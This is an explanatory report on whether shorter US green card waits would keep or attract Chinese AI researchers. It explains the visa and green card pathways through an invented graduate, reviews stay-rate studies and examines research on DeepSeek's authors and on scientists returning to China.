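# Would Easier Green Cards Keep or Attract Chinese AI Researchers?

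## How a Chinese researcher gets a US green card

A green card, formally lawful permanent residence, lets a foreigner live in the United States indefinitely and work for almost any employer. American universities and companies train and employ many artificial-intelligence (AI) researchers who grew up in China, and US law makes them wait years longer for a green card than colleagues born almost anywhere else. The question is whether a shorter wait would lead more of them to stay and others to come.

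A Chinese researcher needs temporary status to live and work in the United States, and separately has to qualify for a green card and then wait for one. Progress toward a green card does not by itself give anyone the right to stay, and much of the strain on Chinese researchers comes from having to maintain temporary status until the green card is granted.

Lin is an invented example of how the tracks fit together. She was born in Wuhan, earned her first degree in China and finished a doctorate in machine learning at a US university in May 2026.

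### From student visa to work visa

Lin entered on an F-1, the ordinary student visa. To get it, she had to satisfy a consular officer that she meant to go home after her studies. A 2020 presidential proclamation stops some Chinese graduate students at this stage over links to China's military. The F-1 covers her degree and then Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign graduates work in their field for 12 months while still on a student visa. Under a 2016 regulation, science and engineering graduates can add 24 months if their employer uses the government's online system for checking the right to work. So Lin can work until about the middle of 2029 without another visa.

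The usual next step is the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. The employer files for it, and it lasts three years and can be renewed once for three more. Congress created the programme in 1990 and the government awards 85,000 of these visas a year, according to Gulf News' *Trump govt proposes $103k fee for skilled worker visa* (2026). Of those, 20,000 go to people with a master's degree or doctorate from a US university. Because employers want far more, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides applications made inside the country, holds a lottery each March. In 2025 it selected about 120,000 of some 344,000 eligible registrations. It selects more than 85,000 because some winners never file. A rule the government adopted in December 2025 gives better-paid jobs more entries in the draw, which should help someone with an AI company's salary. Lin gets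 about three tries before her OPT ends.

Universities, and the nonprofit and government research organizations that the law treats the same way, are exempt from the H-1B cap. They can hire Lin at any time of year, without a lottery. The exemption applies to the employer, so if she spends two years as a postdoctoral researcher and then wants to join a company, the company has to enter her in the lottery like any new applicant.

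The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no lottery and no annual limit. An applicant in the sciences needs either a major international prize or evidence on at least three of eight criteria, including original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, judging the work of others and high pay. A new PhD with well-cited papers and a record of reviewing for conferences can sometimes meet that standard, though many good researchers cannot at 28. The first O-1 lasts up to three years, and USCIS can extend it a year at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. Lin needs an employer or agent to file for her.

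### The H-1B fee

In September 2025 President Trump also proclaimed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions, relying on his power to restrict entry into the country. The proclamation was to last twelve months from 21 September 2025 unless he extended it. USCIS interpreted the proclamation as applying to workers outside the United States, so a company hiring a graduate like Lin, who was already there and only changing status, generally did not have to pay. A federal judge in Washington upheld the charge in December 2025. Another judge ruled it unlawful about two months before the government tried again in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*).

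The second attempt has a different legal basis. On 24 August 2026 the government proposed a charge of $103,265 to recover the cost of running the immigration system. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), employers would pay it at filing, on top of existing fees, for every petition that counts against the cap, including those in the allotment for holders of US advanced degrees. The department expects to collect about $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee* (2026). Petitions from universities and certain research organisations would be exempt because they fall outside the cap.

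The proposal matters more than the proclamation did for Chinese researchers with US doctorates, because it does not exempt people already in the country. Mullick (2026) noted in *U.S. proposes $103,265 fee for new H-1B cap-subject petitions* that it could raise costs for F-1 graduates. A leading AI company can probably pay $103,265 for a researcher it badly wants, but a start-up with eight employees may not be able to. The fee would probably push start-ups' hires towards the O-1 or keep them in universities. The department gave the public 30 days to comment, and it cannot collect the fee until it issues a final rule.

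### The petition

None of these visas turns into a green card, which requires a separate immigrant petition. Researchers mostly use two of the five employment-based categories, EB-1 and EB-2.

The EB-1 category is for outstanding achievement and has two routes that suit scientists. The extraordinary-ability route lets a researcher petition for herself without a job offer. She must have won a major prize or meet three of ten criteria, and the officer then judges whether she belongs to the small percentage at the very top of her field. The route for outstanding professors and researchers has a somewhat lower bar, but the employer must petition, and the applicant needs at least three years of research experience and an offer of a permanent research job.

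EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. The employer must ordinarily first obtain a labour certification, which means advertising the job at the going wage and persuading the Department of Labor that no qualified American worker is available. In 2025 the department took more than a year to decide a typical case.

A researcher can petition without an employer or a labour certification by requesting a national interest waiver. USCIS applies a three-part test from a 2016 decision, *Matter of Dhanasar*. The proposed work must have substantial merit and national importance, the applicant must be well placed to advance it, and waiving the usual requirements must, on balance, benefit the country. Since 2022, USCIS has instructed officers in its guidance to treat a doctorate in a critical and emerging technology, which includes AI, as an especially positive factor when the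 applicant's planned work relates to it. This is often the first realistic petition for someone in Lin's position, because the applicant must show promise rather than the acclaim required for EB-1.

An applicant's priority date sets their place in the queue. If the petition needs a labour certification, the priority date is the day the employer applied for the certification. Otherwise, it is the day USCIS received the petition. Once USCIS approves a petition, the applicant normally keeps that date for later petitions, even in another category or with another employer. Lin can therefore benefit from filing for a waiver in EB-2 now. If USCIS approves that petition, she can build her record, win approval in EB-1 in 2030 and keep her 2026 date.

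Filing early can also make travel risky. An F-1 holder who has asked to immigrate may struggle to convince a consular officer that she plans to go home, so if Lin files during OPT, she should be cautious about any trip that requires a new student visa. H-1B holders don't have this problem because the law lets them seek permanent residence while on that visa.

### The queue

After approval, Lin waits behind everyone with an earlier date. Congress set a minimum of 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, plus any family-sponsored visas left unused the year before. The U.S. Department of State's *Visa Bulletin* (2026) for September put the total for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, at 186,317. EB-1 and EB-2 each get 28.6 percent of the total. Visas for spouses and children come from the same supply, so a researcher who immigrates with a husband and a daughter uses three.

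A per-country cap normally limits people born in any one country to 7 percent of the year's family-sponsored and employment-based green cards combined, which came to 28,862 in fiscal 2026. The cap is the same for every country, regardless of population. When a country's demand exceeds it, the State Department divides that country's green cards among the categories in proportion to their size, as it now does for China, India, Mexico and the Philippines. In fiscal 2026, China's share was about 3,730 green cards in EB-1 and the same number in EB-2, including those for family members. In a year with the minimum of 140,000 employment-based green cards, it would be about 2,800 in each.

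If a category has more visas than applicants, the department issues the remainder in order of priority date, without regard to the 7 percent limit. Unused EB-1 visas go to EB-2, and unused EB-2 visas go to EB-3, while unused visas from the two smallest categories go to EB-1. In a year with many unused visas, Chinese applicants can therefore receive well above China's share, though Indian applicants also benefit and often come first because they have older priority dates.

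US law counts each immigrant against the cap for his or her country of birth, a practice that goes back to the national-origins quotas of the 1920s. Nobody can shorten the wait by acquiring a new passport. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai waits in the Chinese queue, and a Chinese citizen born in Singapore is counted under Singapore's cap. The main exception is that an applicant may use a spouse's country of birth, so Lin could leave the Chinese queue by marrying a man born in France.

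### The current cutoff dates

Each month the State Department publishes a cutoff date for every category and country that has a queue. The cutoff is the priority date of the first applicant the department could not reach within the limits, and only people with earlier dates can receive a green card. For December 2026, Visaserve's *Visa Bulletin* (2026), a law firm's copy of the department's charts, lists China's cutoffs as 1 August 2023 in EB-1 and 1 October 2021 in EB-2, both unchanged from November. Rivera's *Estados Unidos advierte que algunas visas de inmigrante podrían agotarse* (2026) reports the same EB-1 date from the bulletin. A year earlier, the dates were 22 January 2023 and 1 June 2021, according to UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* (2025).

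| Bulletin | China, EB-1 | China, EB-2 | Most countries, EB-1 | Most countries, EB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 22 January 2023 | 1 June 2021 | no queue | 1 February 2024 |
| September 2026 | 1 July 2023 | 1 September 2021 | no queue | no queue |
| December 2026 | 1 August 2023 | 1 October 2021 | no queue | 1 April 2025 |

The last column explains much of China's trouble in EB-2. In September most of the world had no queue there. When the new fiscal year began in October, employment dates moved backwards for the first time in 2026, as The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026) reported. They advanced slightly in November and did not move in December. Once applicants from everywhere else are queuing too, EB-2 has no spare visas to pass to China, and Chinese applicants are limited to their 7 percent.

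A second chart sets the dates that determine when people may file the last application, for "adjustment of status", without leaving the country. These filing dates are later than the cutoffs: in December they are 1 July 2024 for China in EB-1 and 1 January 2023 in EB-2. USCIS decides every month which chart to use, as NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) explains, and for December it is using the filing-date chart.

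### How long Lin would wait

If Lin files for a national interest waiver on 1 December 2026 and USCIS approves it, her priority date will be five years and two months after the December cutoff for EB-2. If she had qualified for EB-1 on the same day, the gap would be three years and four months. These gaps measure how long ago the people now at the front of each queue joined it. People often quote them as waiting times, but Lin's wait depends on how many people are ahead of her and how many visas China gets each year.

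Estimating the wait from the queue's recent speed gives a different result. Over the twelve months to December 2026, the Chinese EB-1 cutoff advanced 191 days and the EB-2 cutoff 122 days. At that pace, the EB-1 cutoff would reach Lin's date in a little over six years and the EB-2 cutoff in more than fifteen.

Those numbers are also unreliable for planning, because the past year was unusual. The department acknowledged in its September bulletin that immigrant visa issuance had fallen, partly because of the president's policies, and that it had moved dates forward so that available visas would not go unused. Those policies included two proclamations restricting entry by nationals of certain countries, not including China. Grados (2026), in *Green Card en EEUU*, reported the proclamations as part of the department's explanation in December. A later administration could lift the restrictions,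 and demand from those countries would then return.

The supply of visas is just as hard to predict. Rivera reported the legal floor of 140,000 for fiscal 2027, a quarter below the 2026 total. If many family-sponsored visas went unused in 2026, the law will add them to the 2027 total, perhaps raising it well above the floor. The State Department did not receive the data it needed to set the 2026 total until 24 July, almost ten months into the fiscal year.

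The cutoff also doesn't show how many people hold each priority date. If one month of 2023 has twice as many Chinese applicants as the month before, the line will slow down there even though the law hasn't changed. Some of the people ahead of Lin will drop out of the count because they leave the country, leave the Chinese queue through marriage, or receive a green card in another category. The cutoff can also move backward. Rivera reported the department's warning that this may happen during fiscal 2027, and Grados noted that applicants who were eligible before such a move may have to wait until the cutoff reaches their date again. In the extreme case of India, EB-2 applicants could get no visas in September.

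A labmate of Lin's who has the same publications but was born in Germany faces almost none of this. He can file his EB-1 petition and his adjustment application on the same day, though USCIS must still decide that he qualifies.

### What people can and cannot do while they wait

An approved petition does not let Lin stay in the country, and her risk of having to leave is greatest early in the wait. If she loses every H-1B lottery and her OPT runs out in 2029, she will keep her place in the queue but have to leave, unless a university hires her or she qualifies for an O-1.

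A Chinese researcher is less likely to have to leave the United States once she holds an H-1B. Since 2000, the law has allowed H-1B workers with an approved green card petition to renew beyond six years, normally three years at a time, if the per-country cap is all that keeps them from a green card. She can live in the country this way for a decade or longer, so a long queue need not force her out. But the wait keeps her dependent on an employer's sponsorship, a harm that is harder to measure.

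An H-1B worker can start a new job as soon as USCIS receives the new employer's petition, without another lottery if she has already won a place under the cap. An O-1 worker must wait until USCIS approves the new employer's petition. An H-1B or O-1 worker who loses her job has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If her green card depends on a labour certification, a new employer usually has to repeat the certification and the green card petition, though she keeps her priority date. A self-petitioner such as Lin keeps her petition if she continues the work it describes.

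Temporary workers who travel abroad also risk a delayed return. They generally need a valid visa in their passport to re-enter the United States, and may have to renew it at a consulate abroad. The State Department can hold applications from Chinese scientists in sensitive fields for extra security checks, so a trip to attend a conference or visit a sick parent can keep them away from the laboratory for weeks or months.

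Founding a company on an H-1B is possible but awkward. H-1B holders may own shares in a company, but they may work only for employers that have petitioned for them. Since January 2025 the rules have expressly allowed a start-up to sponsor a founder who controls it, initially for 18 months rather than the usual three years. The start-up must still be far enough along to show USCIS that it has a genuine skilled job for the founder, which is hard at a stage when most founders have little money and only a pitch.

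Much of this eases once the filing date reaches the researcher's priority date and she submits the adjustment application. According to EB-5 Insights, a law-firm blog on investor visas, she can then apply for a work permit that isn't tied to one employer and a travel document that lets her leave the country and return. After the application has been pending for 180 days, she can move to a similar job without starting again. Because she gains much of a green card's freedom before getting the card, the filing date matters almost as much as the cutoff. In December, the filing date for Chinese applicants is 11 months later than the cutoff in EB-1 and 15 months later in EB-2, so researchers with more recent priority dates can apply.

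The wait also affects spouses. The spouse of an F-1 student or an O-1 worker cannot work on dependent status. Under a 2015 regulation, the spouse of an H-1B worker can get a work permit once USCIS has approved the worker's green-card petition. If Lin's husband is also an engineer, he may be unable to work for her first years after the doctorate unless he gets his own work visa, and her early petition would then help his career more than hers.

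## How many Chinese researchers stay in the United States

Most Chinese citizens who earn science doctorates at US universities stay in the country for years afterwards, despite the green card queue. Recent studies put the share between 80 and 95 percent, depending on whom they counted and when. A higher share would leave fewer people who might stay only if the wait were shorter.

### What a stay rate counts

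A stay rate is the share of a defined group who live in the United States on a stated date. The main federal figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an agency within the National Science Foundation. Its *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) covers people who earned a US doctorate in science or engineering while on a temporary visa, and reports the share living in the country on 1 February 2023. NCSES publishes a short-term rate for people about five years past graduation and a long-term rate for people about ten years past it. A researcher who spent 2021 in Shanghai and came back in 2022 counts as staying. Immigration status doesn't affect the count, so a postdoc with two months left on her visa is also included.

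Suppose 20 Chinese students finish doctorates in Lin's department in the summer of 2026. Two return to China that August. One leaves in 2029, when her OPT runs out, and another in 2033 for a professorship in Hangzhou. The stay rate is 90 percent in early 2027, 85 percent in early 2031 and 80 percent in early 2036. But a researcher who tracks only the 17 people still in the country in early 2031 will find 16 of them there in early 2036 and report a stay rate of 94 percent.

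Including the department's master's graduates would lower the rate. O'Brien, of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, found that about half of foreign master's graduates stay long term, compared with three-quarters of PhDs and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates. If the department had 80 master's graduates alongside its 20 PhDs, and half of the master's graduates stayed, its rate in 2036 would be 56 percent.

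What new PhDs say they will do is a separate measure. In the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of people receiving US research doctorates, NCSES asks graduates where they intend to live next. According to NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026), 81.8 percent of Chinese science and engineering PhDs from 2016–19 planned to stay. That is very close to the 83 percent of the 2017–19 graduates whom NCSES found living in the country in 2023, though the agreement is partly luck. NCSES divides by all graduates, including those who gave no plans, so a blank answer lowers the figure as much as a decision to go home. In computer science, only about 10 percent of Chinese PhDs reported plans to leave in each year from 2005 to 2018, as Remco Zwetsloot wrote in Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*

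NCSES also records definite commitments, meaning jobs or postdoctoral posts in the United States that graduates have already secured. Only 54.2 percent of the same Chinese graduates had one. Both measures show changes in graduates' plans within a year or two, whereas a five-year stay rate takes at least five years to measure.

### The record up to 2019

*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), a detailed study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares stay rates by nationality. It uses another federal survey, the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which NCSES sent to a sample of about 125,000 people with US doctorates. More than 55,000 Chinese citizens earned US doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) between 2000 and 2015, and about 50,000 of them, or 90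 percent, were living in the United States in February 2017. The rate was 87 percent for Indians and 66 percent for other international graduates.

The study counted every graduating class on the same day rather than following people over time. Among the Chinese graduates, 94 percent of those from 2014–15 were in the United States, 86 percent of those from 2012–13 and 96 percent of those from 2000–01. Corrigan and colleagues inferred that most of the Chinese graduates who leave do so right after finishing. The two most recent figures don't fit that well, because graduates about two years past the degree were more likely to be in the country than those about four years past it. Some may leave when their OPT ends, or more of the 2012–13 graduates may have gone home right after graduating.

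Most Chinese PhDs from those years also got a green card within about six years of graduating. Only 5 percent of the 2004–07 Chinese graduates were still on temporary status in 2017, compared with 12 percent of their Indian counterparts. Lin could get a green card that quickly only if she qualified for EB-1 and the queue kept moving at its recent speed. The 90 percent figure therefore comes from people who faced a much shorter wait than many Chinese graduates face now.

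For *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at US universities. Around 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent were still there five years later. Among Chinese graduates, 91 percent were still there after five years. The rate was also above 90 percent for Indians, Iranians and Taiwanese, and around 75 percent for Europeans. Fewer than one in five of the graduates who left went to China.

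The histories stopped at five years, and Zwetsloot compared graduates of 2014 with those of 2018, so the 91 percent figure probably depends on people who finished at the start of that period. The figure also leaves out most foreigners with US degrees in AI. By his count, only 5 percent of them had doctorates and 79 percent had master's degrees, and nobody was tracking where the master's graduates went.

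### The newest federal figures

The latest stay rates are lower than CSET's, though still high. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) reports that 13,150 of the roughly 15,800 Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 were living in the United States in 2023. That is 83 percent, compared with 86 percent for Indians and 73 percent for all nationalities. Among Chinese graduates of 2012–14, about ten years past the degree, the rate was 85 percent. For comparison, NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024) covers the previous round of the survey.

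| Chinese PhD graduates of | Counted in | Years since PhD | Share in the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–15 (STEM) | February 2017 | 2 to 17 | 90% | Corrigan and colleagues |
| 2015–17 (science and engineering) | 2021 | about 5 | 88% | NCSES |
| 2010–12 (science and engineering) | 2021 | about 10 | 81% | NCSES |
| 2017–19 (science and engineering) | February 2023 | about 5 | 83% | NCSES |
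| 2012–14 (science and engineering) | February 2023 | about 10 | 85% | NCSES |

Between the two rounds, the five-year rate fell by five percentage points and the ten-year rate rose by four. The fall might be real, since the 2017–19 graduates began their careers amid visa restrictions, a trade war and a pandemic. But the survey is too noisy to put much weight on a change of that size. For example, the ten-year rate for graduates of all nationalities in computer and mathematical sciences rose from 63 percent in 2021 to 76 percent in 2023, and behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much between graduating classes two years apart.

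The survey also has trouble reaching people who have left the United States. The National Science Foundation warned researchers that more graduates abroad than in the United States had failed to answer the 2019 round, so Corrigan and colleagues used 2017 data instead. NCSES's *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* (2026), a chart of the rates since 2003, has no 2019 figure. If NCSES's statistical weighting does not fully correct for missing answers from abroad, the true stay rates are somewhat lower than the published ones.

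The CSET study and the 2023 federal survey both cover Chinese graduates of 2012–14, so comparing them gives a rough check on later departures. The CSET counts imply that about 89 percent of these graduates were in the United States in February 2017, assuming that the 2014 graduates stayed at the same rate as the 2014–15 group. The federal survey put the share at 85 percent six years later. By these figures, only about four in every hundred left, net of returns, during years when many were waiting for a green card or had just received one. The two studies define fields slightly differently, and an error of a few points in either would halve or double the estimated loss.

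In the 2023 count, about 2,700 of the 2017–19 Chinese graduates across all fields of science and engineering were living outside the United States, or about 900 from each year's class. Better policy might have kept some of them, but many would have left no matter how short the green card queue was.

Chinese PhDs were about as likely to plan to stay in the United States in 2024 as in 2018. Across all fields, the share planning to stay was 79.4 percent in 2018, 73.8 percent in 2021, and 79.3 percent in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. In science and engineering, the share fell slightly over a longer period, from 82.7 percent in 2012–15 to 78.7 percent in 2020–23. Over the same period, the share with a definite US commitment, such as a job, rose from 49.4 to 60.1 percent.

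The job market may have worsened since then. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026) shows that the share of new PhDs of all nationalities with a definite commitment in any country fell in every broad science and engineering field between 2023 and 2024. It fell by six percentage points in mathematics and by one or two in computer science. These graduates finished by mid-2024, before the second Trump administration, and federal data on later classes will take time to appear.

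### Beyond ten years

NCSES follows graduates for about a decade. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period by matching US dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with the graduates' later publications. It takes each graduate's country from the institution listed on those publications. About 10 percent of the graduates had left the United States within five years and 25 percent within fifteen. Among those with AI-related dissertations, between 20 and 30 percent had left within fifteen years.

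These are shares of all graduates, including Americans, so the rate among foreigners must be higher. In each class, the number who had left after fifteen years was about half the number of foreign graduates. Some of those who left were US citizens, so the share of foreigners who left must be smaller than that, but it may well exceed the federal ten-year figure of 32 percent of foreign graduates of all nationalities living abroad. Shvadron and colleagues counted only graduates with at least five papers, so they also missed people who joined a company and stopped publishing. They did not calculate a rate for Chinese citizens, few of whom seem to have left between the fifth and tenth years.

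### Carnegie's hundred researchers

Federal surveys cannot identify the most accomplished people in AI, who matter most to American companies. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines what happened to some of them. It builds on an earlier project that Sheehan worked on at the Paulson Institute, which studies US-China relations.

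That project drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that takes about a fifth of submissions. The Paulson team used LinkedIn, personal websites and university pages to record where each of the 675 authors had earned a first degree, had attended graduate school and was working at the time. Of these authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an institution headquartered in the United States. In 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the same 100 people again. When someone had two affiliations, such as a company job and a university title, Sheehan and Zhuang used the one under which the person published new research, and checked personal websites if that did not settle it.

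Eighty-seven of the original hundred researchers were still at US institutions. Forty-one worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the company employees were at one of seven technology giants, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, and three of the 87 had founded start-ups in the United States. Ten researchers had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries. The ten who moved to China were influential, and included two founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities.

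Keeping 87 percent over six years means losing a little over 2 percent a year, but the sample has only 100 people. If they were a simple random draw from all such researchers, the true share still at US institutions could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. That range includes CSET's earlier 91 percent, and also a departure rate twice as high. The Paulson team sampled papers and included every author, so the sample contains colleagues from the same laboratory who may have made similar choices, which widens the range further. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house research group, gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the whole 2019 sample and a larger one for subgroups.

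The count appears to place researchers by the country where their institution has its headquarters, which isn't always where they live. If so, someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would be among the 87, and someone in Tencent's American office would be among the ten. Probably few researchers are in either situation, but one or two would move the result by a percentage point or two.

A more important limitation is that all hundred researchers were already at US institutions in 2019, so the study left out anyone who had gone home after a doctorate in 2016. Some of the hundred were students and others were well into their careers. The same kind of omission raised the stay rate in Lin's department from 80 percent to 94 percent when only 17 people were counted. Carnegie's figure shows that established researchers mostly stayed through six difficult years, but it doesn't measure the chance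 that a new Chinese PhD will stay.

Sheehan and Zhuang also did not record immigration status. By 2025 some of the 87 may have been citizens, and others may still have been waiting for a green card. A shorter queue would have done little to keep the ten who went to China if most of them already held green cards, but it might have done a lot if most were still waiting. The study cannot distinguish these cases. It also does not cover people who reached the United States after 2019, and Sheehan and Zhuang saw signs that fewer were choosing to come.

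### Graduates since 2025

The closest evidence on the newest PhDs comes from other sciences. The American Institute of Physics contacts new physics PhDs the winter after they graduate and asks their advisers about those who do not answer. Mulvey (2026) reported in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* that 16 percent of the 2023–24 graduates who were not US citizens were living abroad by the following winter, compared with 29 percent of the 2024–25 graduates who were not citizens. This was the largest one-year rise in three decades of data. Mulvey attributed it partly to cuts in science funding and changes in visa policy, though the survey did not ask people why they had left. The figures cover all foreign nationalities and count graduates who were abroad only while waiting for a visa as having left.

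In March 2025 three economists, Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun and Daniela Scur, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in American biomedical laboratories. Seventy-two percent thought they were likely to stay in the country, while 93 percent recalled thinking so six months earlier, according to Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*. Intentions to stay fell more among foreign trainees than among Americans, with the steepest drops among Europeans, followed by Indians and Latin Americans. Unlike a new AI PhD with an offer from Google, biomedical researchers depend heavily on the federal grants that the administration was freezing that spring.

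## Who returns to China, and why

The federal stay rates do not show how many of the Chinese PhDs who leave the United States go to China, or why. Researchers have to find the returnees to learn that, and the most publicised attempt began with the staff of one Chinese company.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou whose R1 model, released in January 2025, set off a 17 percent fall in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Three months later Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined where the people behind the models had studied and worked. They took the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that records the institution each author gives on each paper. Putting those institutions in date order gave a rough career history for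 201 of them.

Johnston and Zegart published an update in June 2026 through the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where Zegart works. They added DeepSeek's papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4, and used a stricter rule for whom to include.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
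| Whole recorded career at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Five or more years in the US | 9 | 13 |

Of the 49 authors with US ties in the 2025 study, 31 had a US affiliation for only one year. Nineteen had started in China, gone abroad and come back, while only seven had moved from China to the United States and stayed. In the 2026 update, 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 13 people who had spent at least five years in the United States also went back, and Johnston and Zegart found that length of stay did not predict whether someone remained. The 80 authors with a US affiliation were the most cited group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each.

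Thirteen people are too few to show that time in the United States makes no difference. If nine of them had returned, the share returning in a larger group of similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent.

The career histories are also questionable. Many Chinese people share a name when it is written in Roman letters, so an automated catalogue can merge several people's papers into one career. The US institutions in the 2025 data include Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell manufacturer, which seem unlikely employers of language-model engineers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is listed as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China. One of the nine long-stayers, Minghua Zhang, is listed at Stony Brook and has the same name as an atmospheric scientist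 there. With only nine people in the group, one or two mistaken identities would change the result.

OpenAlex can also miss time spent in the United States. An engineer who earned a master's degree in Pittsburgh but published nothing there would count as never having left China. The true share of DeepSeek's staff with American training could therefore be higher or lower than 30 percent.

### What a company's staff list can show

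The finding that 70 percent of DeepSeek's mobile authors ended up in China is compatible with more than 80 percent of Chinese PhDs staying in the United States. DeepSeek hires in China, so Chinese researchers who settled in California rarely appear on its papers, however many there are.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States. Half visit for a year, and most of those go home, as visitors usually do. The other half stay five years or longer, typically for a doctorate, and only 50 go back. A Chinese company then hires one in ten of the returnees from each group. The company also credits 18 people in the United States on its papers, mainly former colleagues of its staff.

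| Invented numbers | One-year visitors | Five years or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the US | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Still in the US | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Returned to China | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Returnees on the company's papers | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| US-based authors on the company's papers | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Share of these authors who are in China | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Among all 1,000 researchers, 90 percent of the long-stayers remained in the United States, compared with 20 percent of the visitors. A study of only the company's papers would miss this difference. It would correctly find that 71 percent of the authors with US experience were in China, and that this share did not depend on how long they had spent in the United States. The bottom row would be the same if 100 long-stayers had gone home instead of 50 and the company had still hired five of them.

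A staff list cannot show a stay rate, even with perfect career histories. Sheehan and Zhuang could measure one for their hundred researchers because they started with people at US institutions.

Johnston and Zegart describe two problems for US policy: American-trained researchers leave, and China now produces many who never come. The DeepSeek data support the second point much better than the first. More than half of DeepSeek's authors have no recorded affiliation outside China, and the company has continued to build strong models with them. A shorter green card queue could hardly have kept someone who came to the US for a year and never applied.

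### Counting departures

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used publication records to count US-based scientists of Chinese descent whose affiliation switched to an institution abroad. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to China grew from 48 to 67 percent, according to Kim's *Coming Home*, a think-tank blog post. Moves to China therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 430 a year to about 1,750.

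The South China Morning Post's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions* covered an earlier release of the team's results, which gave a lower minimum for 2021. The two figures may differ because only one counts Hong Kong as part of China.

Departures had been climbing for years, but they rose by 75 percent after 2018, according to a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. In 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many academics with Chinese ties. The timing is consistent with the campaign driving people out, but China was also spending more on research in those years, and the pandemic disrupted careers from 2020, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the rise the campaign caused.

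Shihang Ru and three co-authors used a similar method in a 2026 working paper on elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. They counted anyone with an ethnically Chinese name whose affiliation moved from overseas to China as a returnee. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, there were 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of all returnees over the whole period came from the United States.

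These figures are counts of people, not rates of departure. The population of Chinese scientists in the United States grew over the same period, so departures would have risen somewhat even if each scientist had been just as likely to stay as before. Neither study is specific to AI, and both miss engineers who do not publish. That omission probably matters more in AI than in chemistry because so many AI researchers work for companies.

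### Pay and the chance to lead

In an experiment published in 2013, Robert Zeithammer and Ryan Kellogg asked about 300 Chinese doctoral students in US science and engineering programmes to choose between hypothetical jobs, such as a research job in Shanghai and a better-paid one in California. The jobs differed in salary, location, type of employer and role, which let Zeithammer and Kellogg separate the effect of pay from that of location. They concluded that Chinese graduates tended to stay in the United States because of the large pay gap between the countries, rather than because they preferred living there.

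Ganguli and Gaulé's survey seems at first to point the other way. In 2017 they asked 1,605 chemistry doctoral students at 54 US universities to choose between postdoctoral posts at leading universities in the US and abroad. Postdoctoral pay varies little, so salary should have had little effect on their answers. Foreign students strongly preferred the American post in 61 percent of the choices, compared with 48 percent for American students. The gap was still 13 percentage points after adjusting for the universities' rankings and the students' backgrounds.

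But only 30 percent of the foreign students were Chinese, and the alternative to an American university was often in a third country. A preference for Harvard over Toronto is poor evidence of whether someone would move home to Wuhan. Postdoctoral posts also last only a few years, and many people take one in the United States because it improves their prospects everywhere, including in China. Zeithammer and Kellogg did ask about returning to China, but before the country had much of an AI industry.

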